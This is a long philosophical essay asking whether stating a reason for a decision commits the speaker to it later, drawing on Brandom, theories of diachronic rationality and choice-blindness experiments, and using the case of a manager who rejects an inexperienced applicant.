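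Brandom explains weakness of will by the difference between "should" and "shall". When we say that someone should do something, we attribute a commitment to him, whereas when we say "I shall", we acknowledge a commitment of our own in the way that normally leads to action. The weak-willed manager attributes the commitment to himself, as his colleague does, but doesn't acknowledge it in the way that would have led him to act. Brandom thinks this is no more mysterious than someone making two incompatible claims.

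On this account, the manager was bound by his reason even though it had no effect on him. The account doesn't explain why it had no effect, which is perhaps a question for psychologists. But Brandom can't allow reasons to have no effect all the time, because he thinks we credit people with intentions only if most of what they do makes sense.

### Whether anyone has to honour the score

The manager's colleagues treat him as bound, but a sceptic will say that this doesn't make him bound, any more than treating him as tall would make him tall. Canale asks a similar question about Brandom's whole theory, in which speakers make the rules of language by applying them. It is hard to see how a rule can bind people who make it by applying it.

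Brandom's answer begins with creatures who have no language. They treat some of one another's actions as incorrect by punishing them, for instance with sticks. He thinks norms come from such attitudes, and that once the practice becomes complicated enough, the creatures are making claims and holding one another to them.

Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this can't work. Suppose one of the creatures points at something and makes the sound "red", and a second creature later hits him. She could be responding to the breach of any of several commitments, just as the sums in Kripke's puzzle fitted both plus and quus. If she is only disposed to hit him on some occasions, nothing settles which commitment she attributed to him. If she has a particular commitment in mind, she must already have concepts, and we then have to explain what makes her use of those concepts correct.

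Brandom replies that he never meant to explain norms in terms of anything else, and that there are "norms all the way down". *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* defends him, arguing that we can see the creatures' attitudes to one another as giving rise to genuine norms if those attitudes have the right structure. Hattiangadi objects that Brandom set out to solve the problem raised by Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, and that taking norms for granted leaves it unsolved. In her view, he offers at best a sophisticated theory of dispositions, and he was too quick to reject such theories.

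This seems a strong objection to Brandom's account of where meaning comes from, but it matters less in the manager's case because his colleagues can already think and talk. When they hold him to his view about inexperience, they know which view they mean. Hattiangadi accepts that people can make some things so by treating them as so. Her example is money, where people already have beliefs and intentions. The manager's commitment might exist in the same way.

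Even so, the manager could ask why he should care about it. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom is wrong to compare commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. It is also unclear what the manager would have to do. Shapiro points out that Brandom never specifies what people are committed to *doing* when they are committed to a claim they haven't asserted. The manager is committed to the claim that his nephew lacks experience, but it isn't obvious that he has to say so.

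The manager's clearest duty is to answer when someone challenges a claim he did make. This favours the most lenient of the three commitments a stated reason might carry, which is to account for a difference between the cases. It also suggests why he should honour that commitment. He wants his colleague to take his word about applicants, and on Brandom's account nobody can claim that authority without taking responsibility for defending what they say. He could disregard the score if he didn't mind people ignoring him, though he would find it hard to run a department that way. His colleague would then have to find another complaint, such as unfairness to the first applicant.

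The money comparison raises a further problem. If everyone stopped accepting a currency, it would no longer be money. Perhaps the manager's commitment would also disappear if the whole office forgot what he had said. Some of Brandom's statements imply this, including one Shapiro quotes about norms on which a community's overall assessment "cannot be mistaken".

But Brandom also wants to say that whole communities can be wrong. If everybody in a village thought that ripe Winesaps were green, a villager who said there was a ripe Winesap in the box would still be committed to its being red. In Canale's more sinister example, a community infers from certain characteristics that a woman is a witch, and the inference is bad even though every member accepts it. Brandom can agree, because he distinguishes being entitled to a claim from the claim's being true. Anyone who keeps score can also distinguish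 what the others believe from what is true, and may conclude that they are all wrong.

To allow for this, Brandom concedes that what people are committed to depends on how others *ought* to keep score, which may differ from how they do. The manager would then remain committed even if the office forgot, because somebody there ought to have remembered. But then the fact that people hold him to it can't explain why he is committed, since he would be committed even if nobody did. Shapiro complains that Brandom never shows how people's attitudes could create commitments that go beyond anything they have noticed. He would reverse the explanation and say that the villager is committed to the apple's being red because of what her words mean and what Winesaps are like. He still accepts Brandom's account of asserting as a convincing description of what we do when we take people at their word.

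Brandom's later work draws on the common law for another reply to the worry about people who make their own rules. A judge has to justify her decision by earlier cases, so she tries to find out what the law already requires. But she also chooses which cases to treat as precedents and which facts matter, and so helps determine what the law will require of the next judge. Brandom thinks all concepts become more definite in this way. If so, a person can help make a rule by applying it and still have to answer to how others have applied it.

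Canale doubts that the comparison extends beyond courts. Courts can work like this because other norms, which the judges did not create, establish who must give reasons, how the proceedings run and who may make the final decision. Most offices have far fewer such norms. If the manager thinks that speaking Polish is decisive and his colleague thinks it is a pretext, they can keep different scores for years. There is also no rule about how often the manager may withdraw a reason. He could drop experience as a reason on Monday, return to it on Thursday when a beginner he dislikes applies, and explain each time that he had changed his mind.

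## Consistency over time and the right to change one's mind

A manager who stops counting inexperience against applicants on Monday and starts again on Thursday can say that his opinions are his own on both days. If he was free to adopt the reason, it seems he should be free to drop it. He made no promise to anyone else, so apparently he needs only his own permission. Hobbes made much the same point in *Leviathan* when he argued that someone bound only to himself isn't bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes.

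But "I changed my mind" can describe several different events:

- **New evidence.** The manager reads the records of earlier recruits, which he had never looked at, and finds that beginners did as well as anyone.
- **A new assessment of the same evidence.** He always knew that beginners get invoices wrong in their first few months, but he now thinks this matters less than he used to.
- **Drift.** He never thinks about the question again, and by Thursday inexperience has simply stopped bothering him.

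Hardly anyone objects to people changing their minds because of new evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether reassessment and drift are faults and, if so, what kind.

### Plans, intentions and unified agents

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome holds, roughly, that someone who intends to do something must go on intending it unless something cancels the intention, such as reconsidering it. Suppose the manager decides on Monday to advertise only for experienced people, but on Wednesday he writes an advertisement that says "no experience needed". If his intention simply disappeared, he has breached Broome's requirement. If he reconsidered it on Tuesday, he hasn't, although he may have reasoned badly.

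Something like this requirement seems necessary, because nobody could plan a holiday if intentions lapsed whenever people stopped thinking about them. But it is easy to satisfy. A manager who reconsidered a hiring decision every morning and changed his mind each time would still satisfy it, even though he might never hire anyone.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) uses Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French to discuss people who keep reconsidering. The young man thinks that neither value outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision fits something he cares about, so Bratman accepts that he governs himself both times. But the young man could also have stuck with his first decision without acting against his values, and his choices would then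 have formed a single course of action. Bratman calls such switching "shuffling" and credits Broome with the problem behind the example. His principle is roughly that if someone has settled on a plan, and carrying it out would still fit what she stands for, dropping it makes her less self-governing over time.

Bratman once argued for this from the function of intentions, which is to settle practical questions. He now thinks that argument is inconclusive, because a critic could reply that an intention settles a question only for as long as the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it, and the young man never thought that. So Bratman compares one person acting over time with several people acting together. People acting together intend to reach their goal partly through one another's intentions, and they fit their plans to each other's. Someone preparing for an interview does much the same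 when she chooses a strategy in the morning and fills in the details that evening to suit it. The comparison works best with a cathedral that takes generations to build, since the early masons can affect what the later ones do but not the reverse.

Bratman counts policies about how much weight to give a consideration as plans, so the manager's view of inexperience could be a plan. Suppose his department could do equally well with a few experienced people or with a larger number of eager beginners. If he hires for experience one week and for eagerness the next, he may end up with too few experienced people to train the beginners. Bratman would say that the manager governed himself less well than he could have. But Bratman doesn't think people should stick to their plans regardless. A law student who finds conclusive reasons to switch from criminal law to tort would be stubborn not to, and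 she keeps her larger plan of getting a law degree when she switches.

Temptation is a harder case. In Bratman's example, you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by the evening you will think it better to drink more and that you would regret it afterwards. At the party, keeping the resolution means acting against your current evaluation, which doesn't look like self-government. Bratman answers that you may also care about governing your own life over time, and that this concern can bring your evaluation back into line with the resolution. He insists that the concern is more than a liking for mental tidiness, though other things you care about can outweigh it.

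Bratman doesn't think it gives people a reason to carry out every intention. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, you receive a large reward for deciding today to drink a disgusting toxin later. You get the reward before the time comes to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. Bratman's account does not support drinking the toxin, because you would regret it afterwards, whereas at the party you would regret having given in.

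If Bratman is right, a manager who shuffles has a reason to stop, because he is failing to govern himself well. But that failure is the manager's own loss, and it gives the applicant he turned down little ground for complaint.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that a person who acts on a reason has to regard it as holding on other occasions too, unless she finds a good reason to make an exception. Her view resembles the claim that reasons are general, but she thinks this commitment is necessary for acting at all, not just for governing oneself well. If someone is ready to drop her reason the moment another desire comes along, then whichever desire is strongest moves her, and we can't point to anything she contributed by deciding.

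One of her examples is a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees a book in a shop window and goes in, meets a friend and follows him to a bar, and then leaves before his beer arrives because the noise has given him a headache. His head now hurts too much to study. Jeremy has a reason for everything he does that evening, but he finishes almost none of it, because he gives up each reason as soon as the next one comes along.

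Korsgaard's principle fits Jeremy well, but it is less clear what it implies about the manager. Most people have evenings like Jeremy's and are still capable of acting. The manager also carried out his Monday decision, since he wrote the letter and the applicant didn't get the job. If he was prepared to drop experience as a reason as soon as it became inconvenient, by Korsgaard's standard something was already wrong on Monday, even if no beginner ever applied again. But if he held the reason firmly and later gave it up after careful thought, he doesn't have Jeremy's problem.

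### The case for looking only at the present

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects all requirements that link a person's attitudes at different times. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment, and Hedden defends two claims about it:

- What attitudes you ought to have now does not directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
- Your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

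For the manager, Monday's opinion would then be like the opinion of whoever had the job before him. It might be worth listening to if that person knew the trade, but it would have no special authority.

Hedden's main argument uses puzzle cases about personal identity. In one, a woman steps into a teletransporter in New York that scans and vaporizes her body, and exact duplicates of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman who stepped in. But Hedden thinks we can tell what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe from her evidence, without settling that dispute. He also argues that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind.

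Hedden recognizes that some changes of mind look irrational. Fickle Frank, for example, is a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea, although he learns nothing new all day. Physicists at a conference, by contrast, can disagree without anyone being irrational. Hedden attributes the difference to the physicists having different evidence while Frank has the same evidence all day, not to Frank owing his earlier self agreement. He believes that any body of evidence supports only one set of degrees of confidence, so Frank's beliefs must have failed to match his evidence for most of the day. Someone who always believed what her evidence supported would have stable beliefs for as long as her evidence was stable, without trying to be consistent.

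This explanation works only if there is one right response to the evidence. Hedden's article is about belief, and he accepts that preferences are different, since rationality does not require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The manager's case could be like either. If there is a correct weight to give inexperience in his trade, he got it wrong on one of the two days, and we can criticize him for that day alone. If several weights are reasonable, he may have been justified both times, and Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank doesn't apply. Bratman's young man also has more than one reasonable choice, so the two philosophers disagree most clearly about cases where the reasons don't settle what to do.

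Hedden later extended his view to action in *Reasons without Persons*. A review of the book objects that pursuing goals takes time. To finish a bachelor's degree, for instance, you have to choose a major and stick with it long enough to complete the courses. A defender of Hedden can reply that the courses a student has already passed give her a reason to continue now. This reply works for a third-year student, but not for one who changes her major every morning of the first week, because she has not yet passed any courses.

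Another critic, Abelard Podgorski, argues that we also assess mental processes that take time, such as reasoning, and that these must meet requirements of their own. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that such requirements may exist, as long as they derive from more basic ones about single moments. He still holds his general view, and Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, an MIT News profile, quotes him as saying that the "locus of rationality" is the time slice and not the temporally extended person.

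If Hedden is right, we still need to explain why some reversals look foolish even when each step was reasonable. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) compares two game shows. In one, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one box and then choose which box to take. You slightly prefer the beach and expect to go on preferring it, so you put the voucher in box B. Then you suddenly fancy skiing and take box A. Your choices look irrational, because you could have had both the skiing holiday and the voucher. But putting the voucher in box B made sense if you thought there was at least an even chance that you would still want the beach.

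In the other show, a die determines which box contains the holiday you want, with a five-in-six chance that it is box B. You put the voucher in box B, learn that the holiday is in box A, and take box A without the voucher. You again end up with less than you could have had, but this time people would call it bad luck.

Doody's explanation is that you could have covered up what went wrong only in the skiing case. If you had taken the beach holiday and the $50, everyone would have thought things had gone as you planned. Doody argues that people have a deep desire to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, because they depend on others and want to seem like good teammates. A fickle person is hard to predict, which makes them a poor teammate. When you change your mind in public without needing to, you act against something you want at that moment. Hedden can call that irrational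 without comparing your attitudes at different times.

This may help explain what the manager's statement adds. Because he gave his reason, his colleagues can see when he reverses it, and he has a motive not to. But this is only a motive to look consistent, which he could do just as well by hiring the beginner and then thinking of a difference between the two applicants.

### What people do when a better option appears

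Experiments in *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggest that people tend to keep an intention even when it is no longer the best one. The researchers asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that each move had a 10% chance of going astray. In the last of ten rounds, the program deliberately caused such an error as soon as a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. It pushed the figure one square in the opposite direction, which left the other restaurant closer.

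Thirty-five of the 50 students continued to their original restaurant, even though the experimenters had offered a bonus for efficiency. A simulated agent that only maximized its expected reward never did so in 50 runs. Across all ten rounds, the longer students took to reveal which restaurant they were heading for, the more likely they were to stick with it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that longer deliberation strengthens commitment.

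Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, then varied the company, with 50 new participants in each experiment:

| Who else was there | Share who kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% |
| A program that participants took for another player | 88% |
| Another participant playing on the same screen | 92% |
| Someone sitting in the room reading a book | 86% |

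On Doody's account, we would expect something like this, because people who want to seem steady should be steadier in company. Over half the participants persisted when alone, but Doody could reply that they had internalized the desire. Participants did sometimes change course. When a participant and the program headed for a restaurant at the same moment, the participant kept to the original choice only 77% of the time, compared with 97% when one of them had moved first. The researchers think participants were giving way to avoid a conflict, although they had been told that it didn't matter if both chose the same restaurant.

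These results show that people's intentions have some inertia, but not that people ought to stick to them. The push gave people new evidence about which restaurant was closer, and none of the principles above prohibits responding to new evidence. It also made the route to the original restaurant only about two steps longer, so reconsidering may not have been worth the trouble. Nobody had to give a reason for choosing a restaurant, so we can't tell whether giving one would have made people persist more.

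### Whether a decision creates a reason

One of those students might have said, "I kept going because I'd already decided." If that is a good reason, then people can create reasons by making decisions, and yesterday's decision could bind today's agent in a straightforward way. The trouble is that this would also make bad decisions better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we can put numbers on the manager's reasons for and against refusing all beginners:

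1. Before he decides, the reasons in favour add up to 8 and the reasons against add up to 9, so he ought not to refuse them all.
2. He decides to refuse them anyway.
3. If deciding creates a reason worth 2, the reasons in favour now add up to 10.
4. So he now ought to refuse all beginners, only because he made a decision that he ought not to have made.

Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Stating a reason raises the same problem. If the manager had turned the applicant down for being a Capricorn, saying so wouldn't give him a reason to reject the next Capricorn.

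Broome's requirement avoids the objection because it is about how a person's attitudes fit together. The manager can satisfy it either by keeping his intention or by reconsidering it, so it doesn't follow that he has any reason to refuse beginners. Bratman points out that decisions often create ordinary reasons too, which he calls the snowball effect. Once you have bought a non-refundable plane ticket, for example, you have a new reason to take the trip. Similarly, the manager might have paid to advertise in a magazine that only experienced people read. But his reason would then come from the money he spent, and he would have it even if he had bought the advertisement by mistake.

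Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that people can create reasons by an act of will. In her example, Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. If he is only the barista who makes your coffee, you have no special reason to give him the money, but you may have one if you are committed to him as a partner or friend. Chang argues that committing yourself to Harry means willing that his interests be reasons for you, and that under the right conditions this act of will makes them reasons. She distinguishes these "internal" commitments from promises because nobody else has to know about them. For example, you can commit yourself to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room.

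Chang limits this power in a way that answers the bootstrapping objection. According to Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Chang thinks we can create reasons only when our other reasons have run out, either because they neither favour one option nor make the two equally good, or because it is indeterminate how strongly they favour one. The reasons we create can never reverse what the others support. So Jane, who faces a hard choice between banking and painting, can give herself a reason to become a banker, but the manager can't make it wise to refuse all beginners if the other reasons, on balance, were already against it.

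Schaab's main objection is that, on Chang's view, people can also end their commitments at will. Suppose Jane commits herself to banking and then enrols in art school. She may have failed to honour her commitment or ended it. If every departure counts as ending it, she can never fail, and it is hard to see how something she can't fail to follow could be a genuine reason. Schaab proposes that when we commit ourselves, we hold ourselves accountable and so come under an obligation to ourselves, which other considerations can outweigh.

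This brings back Hobbes's worry about people who can release themselves. Chang mentions Connie Rosati's observation that when someone promises herself she will quit smoking, breaking the promise is different from changing her mind about whether to hold herself to it. If she lights a cigarette at a party while still meaning to quit, she has let herself down, even though she could have released herself beforehand. Chang could say the same about Jane, who might neglect her work at the bank without having given up on banking. The manager who hired a beginner to please a friend is also in this position, because he was free to change his mind but still believed that inexperience counts against people.

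On Chang's account, it still doesn't matter what the manager *said*. If he put his will behind experience, he would be just as committed after sending a form letter, but his stated reason committed him to nothing if he was really looking for someone cheaper. Speech matters more in Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (2022). On this theory, promising to do something expresses that you have resolved to do it, and resolving commits you to doing it, all else being equal. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that normally come with it, even if she isn't in that state, so an insincere promise binds as much as a sincere one.

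Liberman suggests the same approach might work for other speech acts. If it does, the manager who wanted someone cheaper is committed by the reason he gave, even though it wasn't his real one. How much he is committed to depends on what he expressed. If he expressed a resolve to hire only experienced people, he must stick to it unless something relevant changes. But "because she lacks experience" sounds more like a judgment about the applicant, and people are supposed to give up a judgment when they find the evidence is against it. So Liberman's theory may explain why the insincere manager is as committed as a sincere one, without showing that either has to hold the same view next week.

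### Which changes are faults

The table applies the four general views to a manager who has stopped counting inexperience against people.

| | New evidence | New assessment of the same evidence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | No fault | No fault, since he reconsidered | A fault |
| Bratman | No fault if it gives him conclusive reason to change | A loss of self-governance if his old policy still fits what he stands for | The same |
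| Korsgaard | No fault | A fault if he would drop the new view just as readily | A fault if any passing desire could have moved him |
| Hedden | No fault, and he may have to change | The change is no fault, but one of the two assessments may have been | No fault if his present view fits his present evidence |

Chang's and Liberman's positions on drift are harder to determine. Chang allows that people can commit themselves without noticing. Perhaps a commitment can also fade without their noticing, in which case a manager who had drifted would have no commitment left to breach. For Liberman, a resolution holds only if all else is equal. New evidence may mean that all else is not equal, but when a manager merely drifts, only his attitude has changed. If he had made a resolution, he would seem to have breached it.

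On most of these views, the manager may change his mind, but how he does it matters. His colleagues can't see that directly. They see him reject one beginner and hire another, and hear him say that he now thinks differently. If they ask what changed, he can show them the records if he has new evidence, or say what he now thinks he got wrong if he has reassessed the old evidence. If he has merely drifted, he has nothing to tell them, and he may come up with a reason on the spot because they asked.

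## How stating a reason changes the person who states it

A reason that the manager makes up may still change him. Once he has told his colleagues that he turned an applicant down for lack of experience, he may begin to look for experience on every form, even if he never did before. Some philosophers think that people's statements about their own minds often partly bring about what they describe. Psychologists have studied people who gave reasons they can't have acted on, and in a few experiments they later checked whether those people had come to believe what they said.

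### Reporting a mind and making one up

Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people's better view of their own minds doesn't explain an important part of why we normally take their word for what they believe. If a colleague asks the manager whether he believes that beginners make expensive mistakes, the manager will think about beginners rather than search himself for signs of the belief. He will say yes if he concludes that they do make expensive mistakes. Moran calls this kind of answer an avowal.

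The manager could also learn about his belief as an outsider would. He might notice that he double-checks every invoice a beginner writes, and report that he seems to distrust beginners, although he can think of no good reason to. The reliability of that report depends on his evidence. When he avows a belief, by contrast, he is deciding what to think. Moran allows that a person may not always know best what he thinks, but insists that "it is his business", in a passage quoted in *First-person Folk Psychology* (de Bruin, 2016).

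De Bruin objects that people often fail to live up to what they avow. Suppose a smoker concludes that he should stop, but a few months later he is smoking again. He goes over the reasons several times and reaches the same conclusion, but he keeps smoking. His partner suggests that he ask his friends not to give him cigarettes. On de Bruin's reading, Moran would have to call this bad advice, because the smoker would be managing himself as he might manage somebody else instead of making up his mind. De Bruin thinks the advice is sensible, and that a person who avows something takes on the work of living up to it.

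He takes this idea from Victoria McGeer, whose *Mind-making practices* (2015) compares understanding other people to playing chess. Suppose your opponent moves a bishop straight up the board. You tell her that bishops move diagonally, rather than trying to work out which unusual rules would explain the move, and she takes it back. Because players correct themselves and one another in this way, a skilled player can usually tell what her opponent is trying to do. McGeer thinks we can predict one another for much the same reason. We learn what someone who holds a given belief or desire ought to do, and we try to do it when we claim that belief or desire ourselves.

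McGeer supports this by pointing out how angry people get about hypocrisy. We demand an explanation from a hypocrite, and if it is a poor one we tell him to behave differently. If we attributed beliefs to others only to predict what they will do, we would just revise our estimate of what he believes. She thinks a person can fail to live up to his words many times and still keep his authority to speak for his own mind, provided he is willing to adjust when other people point out the lapses. Elsewhere she describes this authority as "maker's knowledge", as opposed to the knowledge of an unusually good observer.

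In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki gives an evolutionary account of the idea. It is hard to work out what people believe and want from what they do, because almost any action fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, as Hempel noted in the case of a man who goes out without his galoshes. Zawidzki argues that humans made one another easier to interpret by imitating and teaching each other and by punishing people who broke the group's norms. In his view, working out what others think became practical only because people had already shaped each other's minds to be alike. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* adds that explaining someone's behaviour is a way of regulating it, and that creatures without language could do this too.

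### How a statement can become truer

Applied to the manager, the mechanism has five steps:

1. He says that he turned the first applicant down because she lacks experience.
2. His colleagues come to expect that he will hold inexperience against other applicants.
3. He now risks criticism if he hires a beginner without explanation.
4. When a beginner applies, he remembers what he said, or a colleague reminds him, and he gives inexperience more weight than he otherwise would.
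5. Inexperience now really does count with him, so what he said fits him better than it did at the start.

Nothing he does later can change why he turned the first applicant down. His colleagues inferred from his words that he holds inexperience against people in general, and only that broader claim can become true later.

In the fourth step, people can also become consistent by changing what they say instead of what they do. De Bruin describes a man who works seven days a week and assures his partner that he wants a real relationship. He may cut his hours to match what he said, which de Bruin calls "upward" self-regulation. Or he may find after several attempts that he can't, and stop saying it, which is "downward" self-regulation. A manager who feels pressure from his colleagues' expectations might likewise announce that he no longer cares about experience.

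How much criticism he risks depends on which excuses he has left himself. Philip Pettit, who has written with McGeer on self-regulation, sorts statements about one's own attitudes by this test in *The Birth of Ethics* (2018):

| How the speaker communicates the attitude | "I misjudged my own mind" | "I have changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting it | Available as an excuse | Available as an excuse |
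| Avowing it | Not available | Available as an excuse |
| Pledging it | Not available | Not available |

Pettit thinks speakers give up these excuses because doing so makes their words more credible. Listeners can see that a speaker without them has more to lose if his words turn out to be misleading.

The manager's explanation looks most like an avowal. He never promised to keep his view of experience, so he can say he has changed his mind. But it would sound very odd if he told his colleagues, "I said that experience mattered to me, but it seems I was wrong about myself," even though this may well be true.

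### Reasons that can't have been the real ones

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour and offer whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the experimenters asked.

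The result shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper was wrong about her reason, because some would have picked the same pair wherever it lay. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call the article's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited work in the recent study of consciousness, yet they could find no research programme continuing it. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy.

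Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues had published the best-known experiment of this kind a year earlier. They asked 120 people to point to the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

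Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap that someone later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they believed or were certain that they would notice such a trick if someone tried it.

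Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. About 13% of these explanations mentioned something that was true only of the face the participant had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, when the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Another 11% fitted only the original choice, as when a participant said "because she was smiling" about a woman who looked solemn. So traces of the real reason sometimes survived, but the speakers couldn't tell them from reasons they had made up.

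In later work the researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps that participants reported but not after the others, which suggests that participants had missed the unreported swaps rather than being too polite to mention them.

Choice blindness also occurs in choices between things other than faces. This matters because little is at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, and a manager may know his own mind better when he hires. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. Researchers in several laboratories have since found choice blindness in financial decisions, eyewitness testimony and judgments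 by touch, and the Swedish group has found it in moral and political opinions.

These experiments rely on deception, and in ordinary life people usually get the option they chose, so the results don't establish how often a manager is wrong about why he rejected someone. But they do show that he could be wrong and sound the same as if he were right.

### What people prefer after defending the wrong choice

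If self-description only reported people's preferences, the participants' mistaken explanations should not have affected their later choices. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this by showing 40 people the same pairs of faces twice. In the first round, participants explained their choices for six pairs and rated both faces. The experimenter had swapped the faces in three of those pairs. In the second round, participants chose again, without swaps or explanations.

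When there had been no swap, participants picked the same face again 93% of the time. They returned to their original choice 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. So people who had missed the swap now preferred the face they had been led to defend more often than not. They also rated that face more highly at the end of the session, when they saw the photographs one at a time.

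Familiarity alone, from holding the photograph of the rejected face, doesn't seem to account for the change. The researchers gave 20 other people some of the photographs they had rejected and asked them to look at each for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These people kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for a group whose photographs had been swapped and who had explained their supposed choices. But the experiment couldn't separate the effect of believing that one had chosen a face from the effect of explaining why, and it all took place in one session.

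*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of giving reasons. It compared people who held roughly the same false belief about their choices, only some of whom had to explain those choices. Participants recruited at Lund University used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements on Swedish politics, such as a proposal that the state take over schools from local municipalities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to have disagreed. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The rest also had to explain why they held that opinion.

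Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They were more likely to correct an answer if they held the opinion strongly and confidently. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again about a week after that. The researchers ran the experiment with 140 people and then repeated it with 232. The table shows how many answers had crossed to the other side of the scale since the beginning.

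| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

Giving reasons made the change larger. Among people who had accepted an altered answer, those who only acknowledged it had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale a week later, while those who explained it had moved about 20. How long they spent explaining made no difference. Some participants began to explain an altered answer and then corrected it. The longer they took to do this, the further they moved towards the opinion they had rejected. The researchers suspect that these people had started to argue for that opinion before correcting the answer.

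The comparison between explaining and acknowledging is weaker than it looks, though. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the alterations, while the others corrected about 45%. This difference may be due to chance, but if it isn't, explaining may have removed people with firmer opinions from the comparison and left a more persuadable group. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, those who explained had moved only about three points further than those who didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance in both experiments. People clearly moved towards opinions they mistook for their own, and giving reasons probably added to this, though that is less certain.

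Other results are mixed. An earlier study of faces by another group found that people's preferences changed soon after a swap but not a week later. Changes in political opinions may last longer because people connect these opinions to other things they believe. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes further studies of opinions and voting intentions close to real elections. In these studies too, explaining an altered answer helped to change people's minds. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite illusion, in which participants got the face they wanted but rejected it because they seemed to have made the wrong movement. This also changed their later preferences.

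### Whether anyone was holding them to it

These findings fit the first and last steps of the mechanism, since people said something about themselves that then became truer. They provide little evidence about the steps in between, because nobody in Strandberg's experiments was likely to criticise a participant for inconsistency. The experimenter avoided discussing the arguments, and participants answered the follow-up questions in writing a week later, among other questions.

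The researchers favour a simpler explanation called self-perception. People work out what they think partly by observing what they have said and done, much as they work out what others think. A participant who sees her mark on the "disagree" side, and hears herself give two good arguments for disagreeing, has evidence that she disagrees. This explanation doesn't require her to care what anyone expects of her. If it is right, the manager could change himself by writing his reason in a private diary.

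Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge, citing Brandom, that an explanation may also work as a public commitment, but they didn't test this. They suggest comparing roles that carry more or less social commitment, such as a politician's and an entertainer's. In the restaurant experiments, people kept to their plans more often in company, but nobody had to give a reason. An experiment on McGeer's mechanism would have to let some people explain themselves to an audience they expected to meet again.

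It would also have to measure conduct. A week is the time between the manager's two decisions, but moving a mark along a line is much easier than turning away a likeable candidate. Choosing a face is a kind of conduct, but it has no consequences. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* went further. The researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches, even four months later. This shows that a false belief about oneself can alter behaviour for months, but the belief concerned a childhood illness, and nobody had to defend a decision.

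### Consistent without being bound

Even if stating a reason reliably made people act on it, it wouldn't follow that they owe it to anyone to do so. Strandberg's participants learned about the trick at the end. Imagine one who had favoured state control of schools, argued against it after the tablet moved her mark, and then opposed it for a week. When the experimenter explains what happened, she goes back to her old opinion. Her consistency during the week gave nobody a right to expect her to keep opposing state control. A friend who had heard her arguments could fairly ask what she now thinks is wrong with them, but the question would be just as fair if the arguments had never influenced her.

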